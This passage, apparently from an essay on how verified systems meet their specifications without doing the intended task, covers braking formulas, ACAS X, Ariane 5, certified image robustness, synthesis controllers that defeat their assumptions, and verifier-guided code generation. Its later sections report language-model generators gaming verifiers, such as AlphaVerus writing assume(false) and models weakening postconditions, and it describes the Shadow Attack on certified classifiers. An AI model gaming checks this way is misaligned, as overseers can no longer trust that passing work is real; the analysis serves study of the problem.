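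They also extended the formula to cover collisions partway through braking, because the original compares only the places where the two vehicles stop. Suppose a lorry travelling at 10 m/s can brake at only 2 m/s², and the car behind it, travelling at 20 m/s, brakes at 8 m/s² after half a second. The lorry needs 25 m to stop and the car needs 35 m, so the formula gives a gap of 10 m. With that gap, the car hits the lorry after one second, at a closing speed of 8 m/s. Comparing stopping places works if the front vehicle can brake at least as hard as the rear one, but the formula has no symbol for this assumption, so a reader who checked only the listed parameters could easily overlook it.

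The proposed remedy is to divide the operating domain into many small parts, each with its own parameters, and to prove safety separately in each. This allows shorter gaps where conditions are good. The proofs then assume that the car knows which part it is in.

### What ACAS X assumes about pilots

Some assumptions concern people. ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed, advises pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. Jeannin and colleagues proved a safety theorem about it in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the theorem's form, here with lighter notation:

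(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol

Here *init* stands for a few simple facts, such as that certain constants aren't negative. L means that following the current advisory will keep the aircraft apart without any further advisory. The expression in square brackets describes one round of events, and the star allows any number of rounds. In each round, the system either issues a new advisory, which must pass the test ?L, or keeps the old one (*skip*). The vertical acceleration then changes and the aircraft move. The theorem is that if *init* and L hold at the start, no sequence of rounds ends in a collision.

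The test ?L is an assumption about the real system. The theorem covers a system that issues only advisories satisfying L, whereas ACAS X takes its advisories from large tables that its developers computed by optimisation. Jeannin and colleagues compared the advisories of the then-current version with L and found conflicts. In those cases, a pilot could follow the advice correctly and still collide unless the system issued a better advisory in time. The conflicts don't prove that ACAS X would have caused an accident, since it can revise its advice, but they identify situations that the theorem doesn't cover.

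The models also assume that pilots react within a certain time, and the 2015 work assumes that the other aircraft keeps a constant velocity. Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude will meet in 30 seconds, and one climbs at 1,500 feet per minute. If the other stays level, they will pass 750 feet apart. If the other also climbs at that rate, they will still be at the same altitude when they meet. Both pilots acted sensibly, but the theorem doesn't apply because the second aircraft changed its velocity.

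*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) replaces this model with a hybrid game in which each pilot makes independent decisions. In the earlier models, a single actor resolved every open choice. The new result covers more of what the other aircraft might do, but it still depends on the first pilot following the advisory. A new version of a theorem can weaken some assumptions and keep others, so they have to be listed again for each version.

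### Ariane 5 and reused software

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence, because its software relied on an assumption that was correct for the rocket's predecessor but wrong for Ariane 5. Nobody had formally verified the software, so no proved property failed. These facts come from the report of the inquiry board chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions.

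The software, which ran in the unit that measures the rocket's position and movement, came from Ariane 4. One step converted a 64-bit number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The developers had identified seven variables that might overflow in conversions like this. They protected only four, partly to limit the load on the processor. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin.

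On Ariane 4, the number stayed within the limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity much faster early in its flight, and the number exceeded the limit. The backup unit ran the same software and had already shut down for the same reason. The main computer then interpreted diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and steered the rocket so sharply that it broke apart. On Ariane 5, the failed calculation served no purpose after lift-off.

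According to the board, the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory data out of the unit's requirements. A proof that the conversion never overflows would not have saved the rocket by itself. The proof would have needed a precondition that the value stays below 32,768, with Ariane 4's trajectory as the evidence for it. It would still have passed the checker after the move to Ariane 5, and someone would have had to compare the precondition with the new trajectory to find the problem.

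Hollander calls the accident a "reuse bug" and concludes that engineers must fully verify each new version of a system and each new operating domain. For proved software, much of that work may be checking whether the old preconditions still hold, which is usually less work than repeating the proof. He also argues that a maker of automated vehicles can't simply trust its software supplier's tests, because the software will run with other sensors in a vehicle that handles differently.

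### Certified robustness and the choice of ε

In the cases so far, something in the surroundings crossed a boundary. The other kind of extremal failure is model insufficiency, where the same rule holds everywhere but the specification is a simplified version of it that is accurate only over a limited range. Image classifiers are a good example.

An image classifier is a program, nowadays usually a neural network, that assigns each image to a class such as "cat" or "lorry". It can be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered so slightly that people see no difference but the classifier gives a different answer. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, note that such alterations are cheap to compute and rarely come about by chance. Certified robustness is a proof that none exists near a given image x. For a classifier f, a distance d and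 a limit ε, the property is

for all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x)

One way to prove that a classifier's label won't change near a given input is to build a network whose scores can't change faster than a known rate L, its Lipschitz constant. The network gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest. If distance is Euclidean and the highest score leads the second highest by m, the label can't change within a distance of m/(L√2). The factor √2 allows for a change that lowers the top score and raises the runner-up at the same time. With L = 1 and top scores of 0.9 and 0.2, the certified distance is 0.7/√2, or about 0.49. The calculation needs only one run of the network.

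The label should stay the same as long as a person would see the same thing, and the property uses distance as a simplified stand-in for that judgement. Suppose inputs are points on a line, with an example of class A at 0, an example of class B at 1, and the true boundary at 0.5. With ε = 0.3, the property requires the label A from −0.3 to 0.3 and the label B from 0.7 to 1.3, which agrees with the intent. With ε = 0.6, it also requires A between 0.5 and 0.6, where the true class is B, and B between 0.4 and 0.5, where the true class is A.

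In this example the error would be detectable, because with ε = 0.6 every point between 0.4 and 0.6 would need both labels, which no classifier could assign. But suppose the nearest example of class B is at 1.3 instead of 1. A classifier that switches from A to B at 0.65 now satisfies the property at both examples with ε = 0.6, yet it mislabels everything between 0.5 and 0.65. The proof succeeds because the data contain nothing from the region where the specification is wrong.

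A similar calculation works for images. Suppose each pixel has a brightness from 0 to 1, and the distance between two images is the largest change to any pixel. At ε = 0.5, every image is within ε of the same uniform mid-grey image, so a classifier that was robust at every image would have to give them all the same label. At ε = 0.4, a white stroke on a black background can fade to 0.6 while the background brightens to 0.4, which leaves a fifth of the original contrast.

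### The experiment on excessive invariance

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested whether robust classifiers had gone past this point. They used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, because it was the only vision task on which researchers had achieved strong robustness. They looked for small changes to an image that alter which digit people see but not the classifier's answer, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, which changes the classifier's answer but not a person's. They call a classifier that ignores such changes excessively invariant.

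For each of 100 test images, a program looked for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and made the original more like it within the permitted distance. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a label other than the original.

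| Permitted change per pixel | Success, automated | Success, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The team then tried a certified network by Zhang and colleagues, which was proven to classify at least 87% of the test images correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automated images with that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, consistent with the certificate, but agreed with the people on only 63% (the paper's introduction says 60%). On the 50 images edited by hand, it agreed with them on 12%. As Tramèr and colleagues say, the mathematics was correct, but the 87% included answers that people considered wrong.

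Networks without certificates showed the same pattern. On automatically generated images where changes of up to 0.4 had altered the human label, an undefended network agreed with people 51% of the time. Five defended networks agreed 8% to 27% of the time, although some of them were not designed for changes that large. When the team trained networks against progressively larger changes, agreement with people fell. Even networks robust to changes of less than 0.1 agreed with people less often than the undefended network did. Choosing a moderate ε may therefore not be enough to avoid the problem.

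Unlike most overly strict specifications, this one was easy to meet, and networks that met it still did well on ordinary tests. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so the data contain hardly any images halfway between a 3 and a 5. The data also contain shortcuts that survive large changes, such as the number of bright pixels, which is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST but presumably a very weak one in handwriting generally.

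The same paper proves that replacing distance with a measure that always follows human judgement is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because one could use that measure to label any image by finding the nearest example. It also shows how poorly Euclidean distance follows human judgement. By that measure, replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple is a change of exactly the same size as adding invisible random noise. Training on shifted and rotated digits helped somewhat, but networks trained this way to resist large changes still agreed with people less than the undefended network did.

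### Evidence since 2020

The experiment used only handwritten digits, so it left open how much the problem matters for photographs. On colour photographs, researchers usually permit much smaller changes, often 8/255 (about 0.03) per value. Some evidence suggests that even standard attacks on such images sometimes change what people see. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examined 2,629 altered images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, that had fooled the study's best network. The study classed 727 (28%) as invalid because the attack had added something that made the original label wrong or had made the labelled object unrecognisable.

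They also estimated that people would score about 90% on the full set of altered images, assuming people correctly labelled every image that the network did. If so, a network that scored well above 90% would probably be giving labels that people no longer agree with. The evidence is modest because the three labellers belonged to the research team, but it gives a rough ceiling for a score that many people would expect to keep rising to 100%.

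Nobody seems to have repeated the 2020 experiment with certified networks from 2025 or 2026, so the recent evidence is indirect. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the size of the set of images that a network confidently assigns to one class. They started from random noise, adjusted it until the network was more than 90% confident of, say, "cat", and repeated this many times. For a standard network, the resulting images varied along about 3,060 effective dimensions, out of a possible 3,072 for CIFAR-10 images, compared with 10 to 20 for real photographs of a class. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones tended to have smaller sets, but even the most robust confidently labelled vast numbers of images in which people would see nothing recognisable.

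This supports the view that robust networks ignore differences that matter to people. The finding differs from the 2020 result because the noise images may be far from any photograph, and certified robustness doesn't cover them. The comparison is also somewhat unequal, because people recognise a cat in a photograph with a little random noise added. Such noise can vary in all 3,072 dimensions, so the set of images people would accept is larger than the set of clean photographs.

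The way researchers define success hasn't changed much either. Brau and colleagues count an image as a success if the classifier labels it correctly and the label is stable within distance ε. This applies the original image's label to everything within that distance, an assumption that failed on MNIST. They say that a certificate shows a prediction to be stable, not correct, and that no current method comes close to certifying correctness. A network can therefore meet this definition and still be excessively invariant. This probably affects few images at the small distances typical for photographs, but it is likely to affect more as networks become robust over larger distances.

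A certified score is also an estimate from a finite test set. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that the certified robustness of networks differing only in their random starting point varies by more than most published improvements. Networks that scored above average on one test set sometimes lost their advantage on another. This is the regressional effect from the drone example, and it adds to any doubt about ε.

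### Certificates on altered images

An attacker can exploit the same property by altering an image by more than the certified distance. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, produced images that looked natural but received the wrong label and a strong certificate. One of the defences they attacked, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image, has a network label each copy and takes a majority vote. A larger majority gives a larger certified distance, though the guarantee holds only with high probability. An altered image usually lies close to the boundary between two classes, so the vote is close and the certificate is weak.

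The "Shadow Attack" moves the image much further, deep into the wrong class, where nearly all the noisy copies get the same wrong label. It keeps the change inconspicuous by making it smooth and about equal across red, green and blue, like a soft shadow. Such a change can move the image a large distance and still be barely noticeable. For example, darkening all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.05 moves it a Euclidean distance of about 2.8, while typical certificates in the experiment covered less than 1.

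On CIFAR-10, the altered images received larger average certificates than natural images at all four noise levels tested. At the second-highest level, the average was 0.65 for altered images and 0.47 for natural ones. The results were weaker on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. The altered images averaged 0.31 against 0.30 at the lowest noise level, but natural images had larger certificates at the two higher levels (0.61 against 0.38, and 1.04 against 0.64). To save computing time, the team tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes on ImageNet, so a fuller search might have done better. Against a different kind of certified network, with a limit of 8/255, about 33% of the altered images received both a wrong label and a certificate, while about 28% of the natural images received both a correct label and a certificate.

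All these certificates were true, because the classifier gave the same label to every image within the stated distance. But the two 2020 studies found that *S*, the set of permitted behaviours, differed from what people want in opposite ways. On MNIST, the altered image was within the certified distance, and *S* excluded the right answer. In the Shadow Attack, the altered image was far from the original, and *S* permitted a wrong answer there because the original's certificate didn't extend that far. A smaller ε reduces the first problem but also protects against fewer alterations. No choice of ε solves the second, because an attacker who knows the limit can go beyond it.

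The Shadow Attack is adversarial because its images hardly ever occur unless someone searches for them. The MNIST images also came from a deliberate search, but the fault they revealed is extremal. The property requires the wrong label for those images however they arise, and someone with untidy handwriting could produce one by accident.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, still consider the misunderstanding behind the Shadow Attack a serious risk. A certificate is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest change of label, but researchers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If an attacker has already altered the image, the nearest change may be back to the correct label. They give the example of a classifier that assigns every image the same label with a score of 0.75, which would certify everything and be useless. They argue that certificates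 may even help an attacker by revealing where not to search.

The guarantee also depends on how distance is measured. A certificate for Euclidean distance gives a much weaker guarantee when distance is the largest change to any one pixel value. In d dimensions, a Euclidean radius of r covers changes of up to r/√d to every value at once, so a radius of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image guarantees only about 0.009 per value, or 2.3 steps on the usual 255-step scale. Rotating or shifting an image is likely to fall outside either guarantee. Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate is still useful if one knows that attackers can't exceed the certified distance, but it is hard to see how anyone would know that for an image classifier that accepts pictures from strangers.

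A certificate on a wrongly labelled image can also be false. Tobler et al. (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found a flaw in an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues, which declared a result robust whenever all the classes had equal scores. When scores are equal, no class has a lead, so there is nothing to certify. An attacker with access to the network could search for an input that made every score zero and obtain a certificate for any distance. Correcting the certifier stops this attack but not the Shadow Attack, whose certificates even a perfect certifier would issue.

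## Specifications satisfied by inaction or by breaking their own assumptions

In the braking and aircraft examples, ice or another pilot made an assumption false. A controller can also make its own assumptions false, and its guarantee then no longer applies. Other specifications are easy to satisfy because their conditions never hold or because doing nothing is enough.

### How "if A then G" can hold without G

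A requirement of the form "if A then G" fails only when A is true and G is false, so it holds whenever A is false. A system that meets the requirement only because A is never true satisfies it vacuously.

Sometimes A can never be true. Suppose an infusion pump must stop whenever its air detector, which reports a percentage, reads above 100. Every pump meets this requirement, even one that cannot stop. The cause is usually a mistake, such as a misspelt signal name or two conditions that can't both be true. The preconditions that the Houdini tool generated, which no valid input met, had the same effect.

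Inaction can satisfy a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. More exactly, every violation of a safety property shows up after a finite time and cannot be repaired by anything that happens later, whereas any finite stretch of behaviour could still continue in a way that satisfies a liveness property. A lorry that never leaves the yard satisfies the safety property "the lorry never hits anything" but violates the liveness property "the lorry eventually reaches the depot".

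Doing nothing satisfies only those safety properties that forbid actions, although people often say it satisfies all of them. "The server answers every request in the next second" is also a safety property by the definition above, because a missed deadline cannot be undone, but an idle server violates it. Switching everything off is also an unsafe form of inaction for a drone in flight.

Finally, the system may be able to make the assumption A false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a coach who promises a team's owners a win as long as no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by working hard, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes. A human engineer would rarely design a controller that breaks its own assumption, but software that designs controllers does so quite often.

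### A delivery robot that blocks its own corridor

Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a controller from a specification. The tool treats the problem as an infinite game in which the environment moves and the controller responds in each round. It searches for a strategy that meets the specification whatever the environment does, or reports that none exists. Specifications nearly always include assumptions about the environment, because an environment with no restrictions could prevent the controller from achieving almost anything.

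Take a hospital robot that carries medicines from the pharmacy to a ward through a corridor with room for one vehicle. A porter's trolley also uses the corridor, coming and going by a side door. In each round, the trolley moves or stays, and then the robot moves one place or stays. Neither can enter the corridor while the other is in it. The robot can't deliver if the trolley stands there for ever, so the engineers write:

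GF clear → GF deliver

G means "at every time from now on" and F means "at some time from now on", so GF means "again and again, forever". The corridor counts as clear if neither vehicle is in it at the end of a round. The robot must keep delivering if the corridor is clear again and again.

One controller that meets this requirement, the *shuttle*, waits until the trolley has gone, drives through the corridor, delivers, and returns in the same way. The corridor is clear each time the robot reaches one end, so both sides of the implication hold. If the trolley never leaves, the left side is false, so the robot still meets the requirement.

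An *idle* robot that never leaves the pharmacy fails the engineers' liveness requirement, because the trolley may come and go, leaving the corridor clear again and again while the robot delivers nothing.

The *blocker* waits until the trolley has gone, drives into the corridor and stays there. The corridor is then never clear, so the left side of the implication is false and the requirement holds, even though the ward gets no medicines. The blocker is also the simpler design, with two states (waiting and parked). The shuttle needs four because it must remember its direction while in the corridor.

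Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, report that existing tools regularly produce controllers like the blocker. They gave the tool slugs a maze with two rows of three cells, where the rows connected only in the middle. A robot had to keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. A moving obstacle shared the maze and was assumed to keep visiting the other two corners. In a good strategy, the robot waits for the obstacle to pass and then takes its turn. Instead, slugs produced a strategy that sent the robot to the lower left corner as soon as the obstacle had moved up, and kept it there forever. The obstacle could then never return to that corner, so the assumption was false. If the obstacle didn't move at the start, the robot parked in the middle passage.

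### Why a search finds the blocked corridor

Blocking the corridor is a causal Goodhart effect, in which the system acts on a proxy and so breaks the proxy's link with the goal. Whoever wrote the requirement assumed the robot would wait for the corridor to clear. Controllers that only react to the corridor and meet the requirement deliver whenever they can. The link breaks when the search includes controllers that change whether the corridor is clear.

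The search has no reason to avoid such controllers. Bloem and colleagues show this with a table of how desirable each outcome is under the plain implication:

| | Assumption false | Assumption true |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee fails | 1 | 0 |
| Guarantee holds | 1 | 1 |

Three of the outcomes count as equally good, so a tool may return a controller that leads to any of them. The failure therefore comes from an optimiser without goals, as it did with the compiler that removed the code for erasing a key.

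Scoring the bottom row 2 instead of 1 would make keeping the guarantee always better, but it would not help a tool that looks only at worst cases to choose the shuttle over the blocker. Synthesis tools usually compare controllers this way. In the shuttle's worst case, the trolley never leaves the corridor, so the assumption is false, there are no deliveries, and the score is 1. The blocker also scores 1, so the tool would still rank the two equally, even though the shuttle does far better with any reasonable porter.

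The plain implication also allows bad behavior when the environment breaks the assumption. Bloem and colleagues describe a flight control system that must work if fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If a 101st plane arrives, a controller that stops serving all planes still meets the specification. Ignoring the extra plane or responding a little more slowly would be much better, but the specification doesn't require the tool to favor either response.

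### Vacuity checks

A model checker is a program that decides whether a property holds by exploring every state that a model of the system can reach. A property can pass this check because its condition never arises. Beer and colleagues pointed this out in 2001 and gave an efficient way to detect it, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026). *LASA* (2025), a paper on chip security, uses a general definition from this line of work, to which Kupferman and Vardi also contributed. Under this definition, a system satisfies a formula vacuously if the formula holds and some part of it has no effect on whether it holds.

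To test whether a part has an effect, a tool can replace it with whichever of "true" and "false" makes the formula hardest to satisfy, and run the model checker again. For the robot, replacing "deliver" with "false" gives

GF clear → GF false

Since "false" is never true, this formula means that from some point on, the corridor is never clear. If a controller satisfies the formula, its success didn't depend on deliveries. The blocker satisfies it, so the check raises an alarm. The formula doesn't hold for the shuttle, because the corridor can be clear again and again.

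The problem is common, at least in hardware. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) cites Beer and colleagues' estimate that about 20% of specifications typically pass vacuously when engineers first verify new hardware. In that team's experience, every vacuous pass pointed to a real problem, which could be in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. The 20% figure is one team's rule of thumb from more than twenty years ago. It describes engineers' first drafts, so it isn't a reliable guide to specifications that language models write or that have already been reviewed.

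When each part of a specification occurs once, checking them all for vacuity takes roughly one extra run of the model checker per part. If a part occurs several times, the problem can become much harder. For CTL, a widely used logic for branching futures, LASA lists it as co-NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Vacuity checking has nevertheless become standard in commercial model checkers. According to *Bounded Loops*, the harnesses that run AI agents have no equivalent of vacuity checking, although they too rely on handwritten checks to decide whether a task is finished. For example, a check that passes when no test has failed also passes when there are no tests.

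Vacuity checks miss some bad controllers because a single good run is enough to pass. Suppose the blocker leaves the corridor to make one delivery whenever the porter has rung a bell in ten consecutive rounds, then parks there again. If the porter keeps ringing the bell forever, the blocker repeatedly clears the corridor and keeps delivering. The formula with "false" in it fails for that run, so the controller passes the check. Yet the ward gets no deliveries in any run where the porter never rings the bell ten rounds in a row.

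Whether the check catches inaction depends on the requirement's wording. Suppose a car never moves. If the property is "whenever the car is moving, it keeps a safe gap", replacing "it keeps a safe gap" with "false" gives "the car never moves". This is true, so the check raises an alarm. If the property is "the car never hits anything", replacing "the car hits something" with "true" gives a formula that no car satisfies, so the check raises no alarm.

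### Requiring something to happen

A stationary car satisfies "never hits anything" without breaking any assumption, so the remedy in that case is to add a liveness requirement, such as "the car eventually arrives". No controller could guarantee arrival without an assumption about traffic, because the road might be closed forever. The new requirement therefore usually takes the form "if A then G", where A is the assumption and G is the guarantee, and the system may be able to satisfy it by making A false. The delivery robot's specification already had a liveness requirement, and the blocker satisfied it in this way.

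Liveness requirements are also very weak. A robot that delivers on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on satisfies the requirement to deliver "again and again, for ever", although its fifth delivery comes after more than 27 years. Such requirements are hard to test because no finite observation can show a violation; as Bloem and colleagues point out, we may just not have waited long enough.

A deadline solves both problems. "A delivery within 30 minutes of each request" is a safety property that an idle robot violates, and a clock can detect the violation. But a deadline requires a stronger assumption than that the corridor will be clear at some point. The engineers have to specify how often it will be clear and for how long, and they may get the numbers wrong.

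Cryptography pairs a prohibition with a demand in the same way. A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier of a claim without revealing the secret behind it, such as a password. The claim is written as a set of equations, called a circuit, and the prover must show that it has values that solve them. A circuit is sound if only true claims have solutions, and complete if every true claim has one.

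In July 2026 the security company zkSecurity opened a contest to write the smallest circuits for given tasks, measured by the number of equations plus the number of variables the circuit allocates. Entrants must submit machine-checked proofs in Lean. The announcement, zkSecurity's *zk.golf*, explains why the proofs must cover completeness as well as soundness. If the rules asked only for soundness, a language model told to minimise the total would probably submit a circuit with the single equation 1 = 0. That equation has no solution, so nobody can use the circuit to prove any claim, true or false. The circuit is still sound, because soundness requires the claim to be true only if the equations have a solution.

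This was a prediction about rules that the company didn't adopt. In its earlier trials, which required both proofs, a language model sometimes came up with unsound shortcuts, couldn't prove them and went back to a correct approach. Completeness rules out the empty circuit, but only for inputs that meet the assumptions in the task's specification. If a specification accidentally included an assumption that no input could meet, the constraint 1 = 0 would count as complete too. A proof that at least one input meets the assumptions would prevent this with little extra work.

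Systems outside the contest are often verified only for soundness. The Ethereum Foundation describes a verification of SP1, a virtual machine that produces proofs that it ran a program correctly. The verification doesn't show that every correct execution satisfies the equations, because that would require reasoning about how SP1 computes the values it fills in. zkSecurity wrote in August 2026 that verification of the equations in such machines had almost entirely targeted soundness. The omission is less dangerous in these machines than in a contest for the most efficient circuit, where an entry that exploited it would win. If no honest proof ever went through, the machine's users would notice on the first day, although they could miss a failure that affects only rare programs.

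### Forbidding the controller to defeat its assumptions

With the delivery robot, the simplest repair is to change the assumption. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) requires that the system can't trivially falsify an assumption, so that some environment could always keep it. Bloem and colleagues describe a related test that swaps the roles and asks whether the environment could keep the assumption whatever the system did. The porter can't keep the corridor clear, because the robot may park in it, so "clear again and again" fails the test. But the porter can always take the trolley out by the side door. The engineers could therefore write:

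GF trolley away → GF deliver

The blocker violates this requirement, because the trolley is away and no medicines arrive. The shuttle still satisfies it. The version with the bell fails too, since an ordinary porter doesn't ring.

However, the test is stricter than necessary. In the maze, the obstacle has to reach its own two corners, which no obstacle can guarantee against a robot that sits in one of them. The specification therefore fails the test even though a good strategy exists. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) describes another kind of tool, which leaves the specification unchanged and finds positions from which the system can break a safety assumption. A designer can then compare these positions with what they expected. This analysis would not cover the robot's assumption, which is a liveness assumption.

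Some synthesis tools for GR(1) specifications, which combine safety conditions with conditions that must hold again and again, interpret the implication more strictly. They require the system to keep its safety guarantees for at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a server that must grant each request in the next step. The assumptions are that the client keeps making requests forever but never repeats one before receiving a grant. Under the plain implication, a server that grants nothing satisfies the specification, because the client can't keep both assumptions. Under the strict interpretation, the same server fails, because it breaks its guarantee one step after the first request, before the client has broken either assumption.

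If the server only has to grant each request *eventually*, the trick works again. There is no step at which the server has definitely violated this requirement, so the strict reading does not prevent this.

Majumdar and colleagues add a condition on the controller, which they call non-conflictingness. At every point in every run, the environment must still have some way of continuing that fulfils its liveness assumptions. The blocker fails this condition because once it has parked, the porter cannot clear the corridor. The shuttle passes, because the trolley can always leave. In the maze, their algorithm produced the strategy in which the two take turns.

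No extra clause in a GR(1) specification could express this condition, because it can't be judged from a single run. Suppose the trolley stands in the corridor forever and the robot waits in the pharmacy. That run is acceptable if the trolley could have left and a conflict if it couldn't, but the events are the same in both cases. The synthesis algorithm therefore has to compare what happened with what else could have happened.

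The new algorithm's running time grows at the same rate as that of the usual GR(1) algorithm, though a particular problem may still take longer. Both algorithms compute sets of good positions by repeated approximation, the usual one in three nested loops and the new one in four. With d levels of nesting, the time grows as n^⌈d/2⌉, where n is the size of the game and the brackets mean rounding up, so the exponent is 2 for both d = 3 and d = 4. The new method covers only GR(1), whereas some of the alternatives that Majumdar and colleagues discuss allow more general assumptions.

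The table compares the remedies on the robot.

| Controller | Original requirement | Vacuity check | Non-conflictingness | Requirement with "trolley away" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | met | passes | passes | met |
| Idle robot | violated | not applicable | passes | violated |
| Blocker | met | alarm | fails | violated |
| Blocker with bell | met | passes | passes | violated |

The blocker with the bell satisfies non-conflictingness for much the same reason that it passes the vacuity check. The porter always has a way to clear the corridor, and the definition doesn't account for how likely anyone is to find it. Nothing in particular would lead a tool to add a bell, so this loophole may rarely matter in synthesis. It would matter more if another part of the specification rewarded the robot for staying still.

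Bloem and colleagues concluded in 2014 that every approach they surveyed fell short of at least one of four goals: keeping the guarantees when the assumptions hold, keeping them as far as possible when the assumptions fail, trying even when success isn't certain, and helping the environment to keep its assumptions. Non-conflictingness addresses the last goal, but it requires only that the robot leave the porter able to keep the assumptions, not that the robot help. It also depends on the model of the game. If the robot's open door blocks the corridor while the robot unloads at the ward, but the model omits the door, the tool will treat the corridor as clear.

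## Code generators that meet a specification without doing the task

The synthesis tools in the robot examples search every strategy in a small game. There are far too many ordinary programs to search this way, so engineers increasingly let a language model propose programs and use a program verifier to reject the ones that fail. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus, a verifier for the language Rust, break the claim that a program meets its specification into proof obligations, such as "this postcondition holds on exit", and pass each one to an automatic solver. The solver often needs proof annotations, such as loop invariants, which are facts that stay true on every pass through a loop.

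### How a verifier's verdict changes what a generator writes

In the simplest arrangement, the model writes several candidates and the user keeps one that passes. Suppose that of 100 candidates for a hard task with a weak specification, one is a correct program with a complete proof, three return a constant that satisfies the specification, and 96 fail. Three quarters of the passing programs are useless, even though the model rarely writes such programs and nobody ranked the candidates.

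Training goes further, because it makes whatever passed more likely next time. Several of the studies below use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model writes a group of candidates for one task, each candidate receives a reward r, and the training software computes

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

It then adjusts the model so that candidates with a positive A become more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose that in a group of eight, seven honest attempts fail and one candidate passes by returning a constant. With rewards of 0 and 1, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The candidate that returns a constant gets an A of +2.6, and each honest attempt gets −0.4, even one that was a single proof step short.

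Early in training, the model may also learn more from tasks with loopholes than from sound ones. If all the candidates in a group pass or all fail, they have the same reward and the model learns nothing. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Max Tan's master's thesis at MIT, gives the chance of a mixed group as

1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K

where K is the group's size and p is each candidate's chance of passing. With K = 8, a sound task that the model solves 1% of the time produces a mixed group about 8% of the time. A task with a weak specification that it passes 30% of the time does so about 94% of the time. The easy task stops teaching anything once the model always passes it, but by then the model has learnt the trick.

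### Who writes the specification

A generator that is given a specification can exploit only the gaps already in it, unless it can edit the specification or switch off the verifier. A generator that writes both the specification and the code can pass more easily by weakening the specification. If it can't prove that its sorting routine works, it can change the postcondition to "the output is a list". In other projects the code is fixed and the model writes a specification for it, so if the code has a bug, the model can get it verified only by writing a specification that allows the bug.

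A weak specification makes a Goodhart effect possible, but the effect also requires selection that exploits the weakness. Good evidence of the effect would be that useless programs or empty specifications become more common as selection continues, or become rarer when someone changes what the selection favours.

### Deleted features and false assumptions

Automated program repair had this problem with tests well before language models. A typical repair tool from around 2010 tries many changes to a faulty program and keeps a version that passes all the tests. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined the patches reported for three such tools. The great majority were equivalent to deleting functionality. If a program crashes while handling a feature, and no test requires that feature to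 work, deleting the feature stops the crash. The team then built a tool that could only delete functionality, and it produced at least as many correct patches as the others.

*AlphaVerus* (2024) describes a system that translates verified programs from Dafny into Rust and uses its successful translations to improve later ones. Because it writes both the Rust specification and the code, it could weaken the specification to make the code easier to verify. To prevent this, the system includes a "critique" stage, in which language models reject translations that don't match the original.

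To see what this stage contributed, they removed it and let the system continue on 100 programs from DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs written by people. The system appeared to translate a large fraction of them, but mainly because it had learnt to write `assume(false)`. An `assume` statement makes the verifier accept a condition without proof, and after a false one every later proof obligation holds vacuously. Programmers use the statement to switch off part of a proof while debugging.

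A simple rule can ban assume(false), but the developers also saw subtler evasions, including small gaps in the translated specifications and degenerate translations. The same system behaved differently when only the filter changed, which is fairly strong evidence of a Goodhart effect.

### Rewarding proofs of fixed specifications

In his thesis, Tan trained a small open language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on Dafny tasks. Each task gave the model a programming exercise in words, a formal specification and an empty method to fill in. A program scored 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled and 0 otherwise. It also scored 0 if it changed a precondition or postcondition, or used a known way to switch off the verifier.

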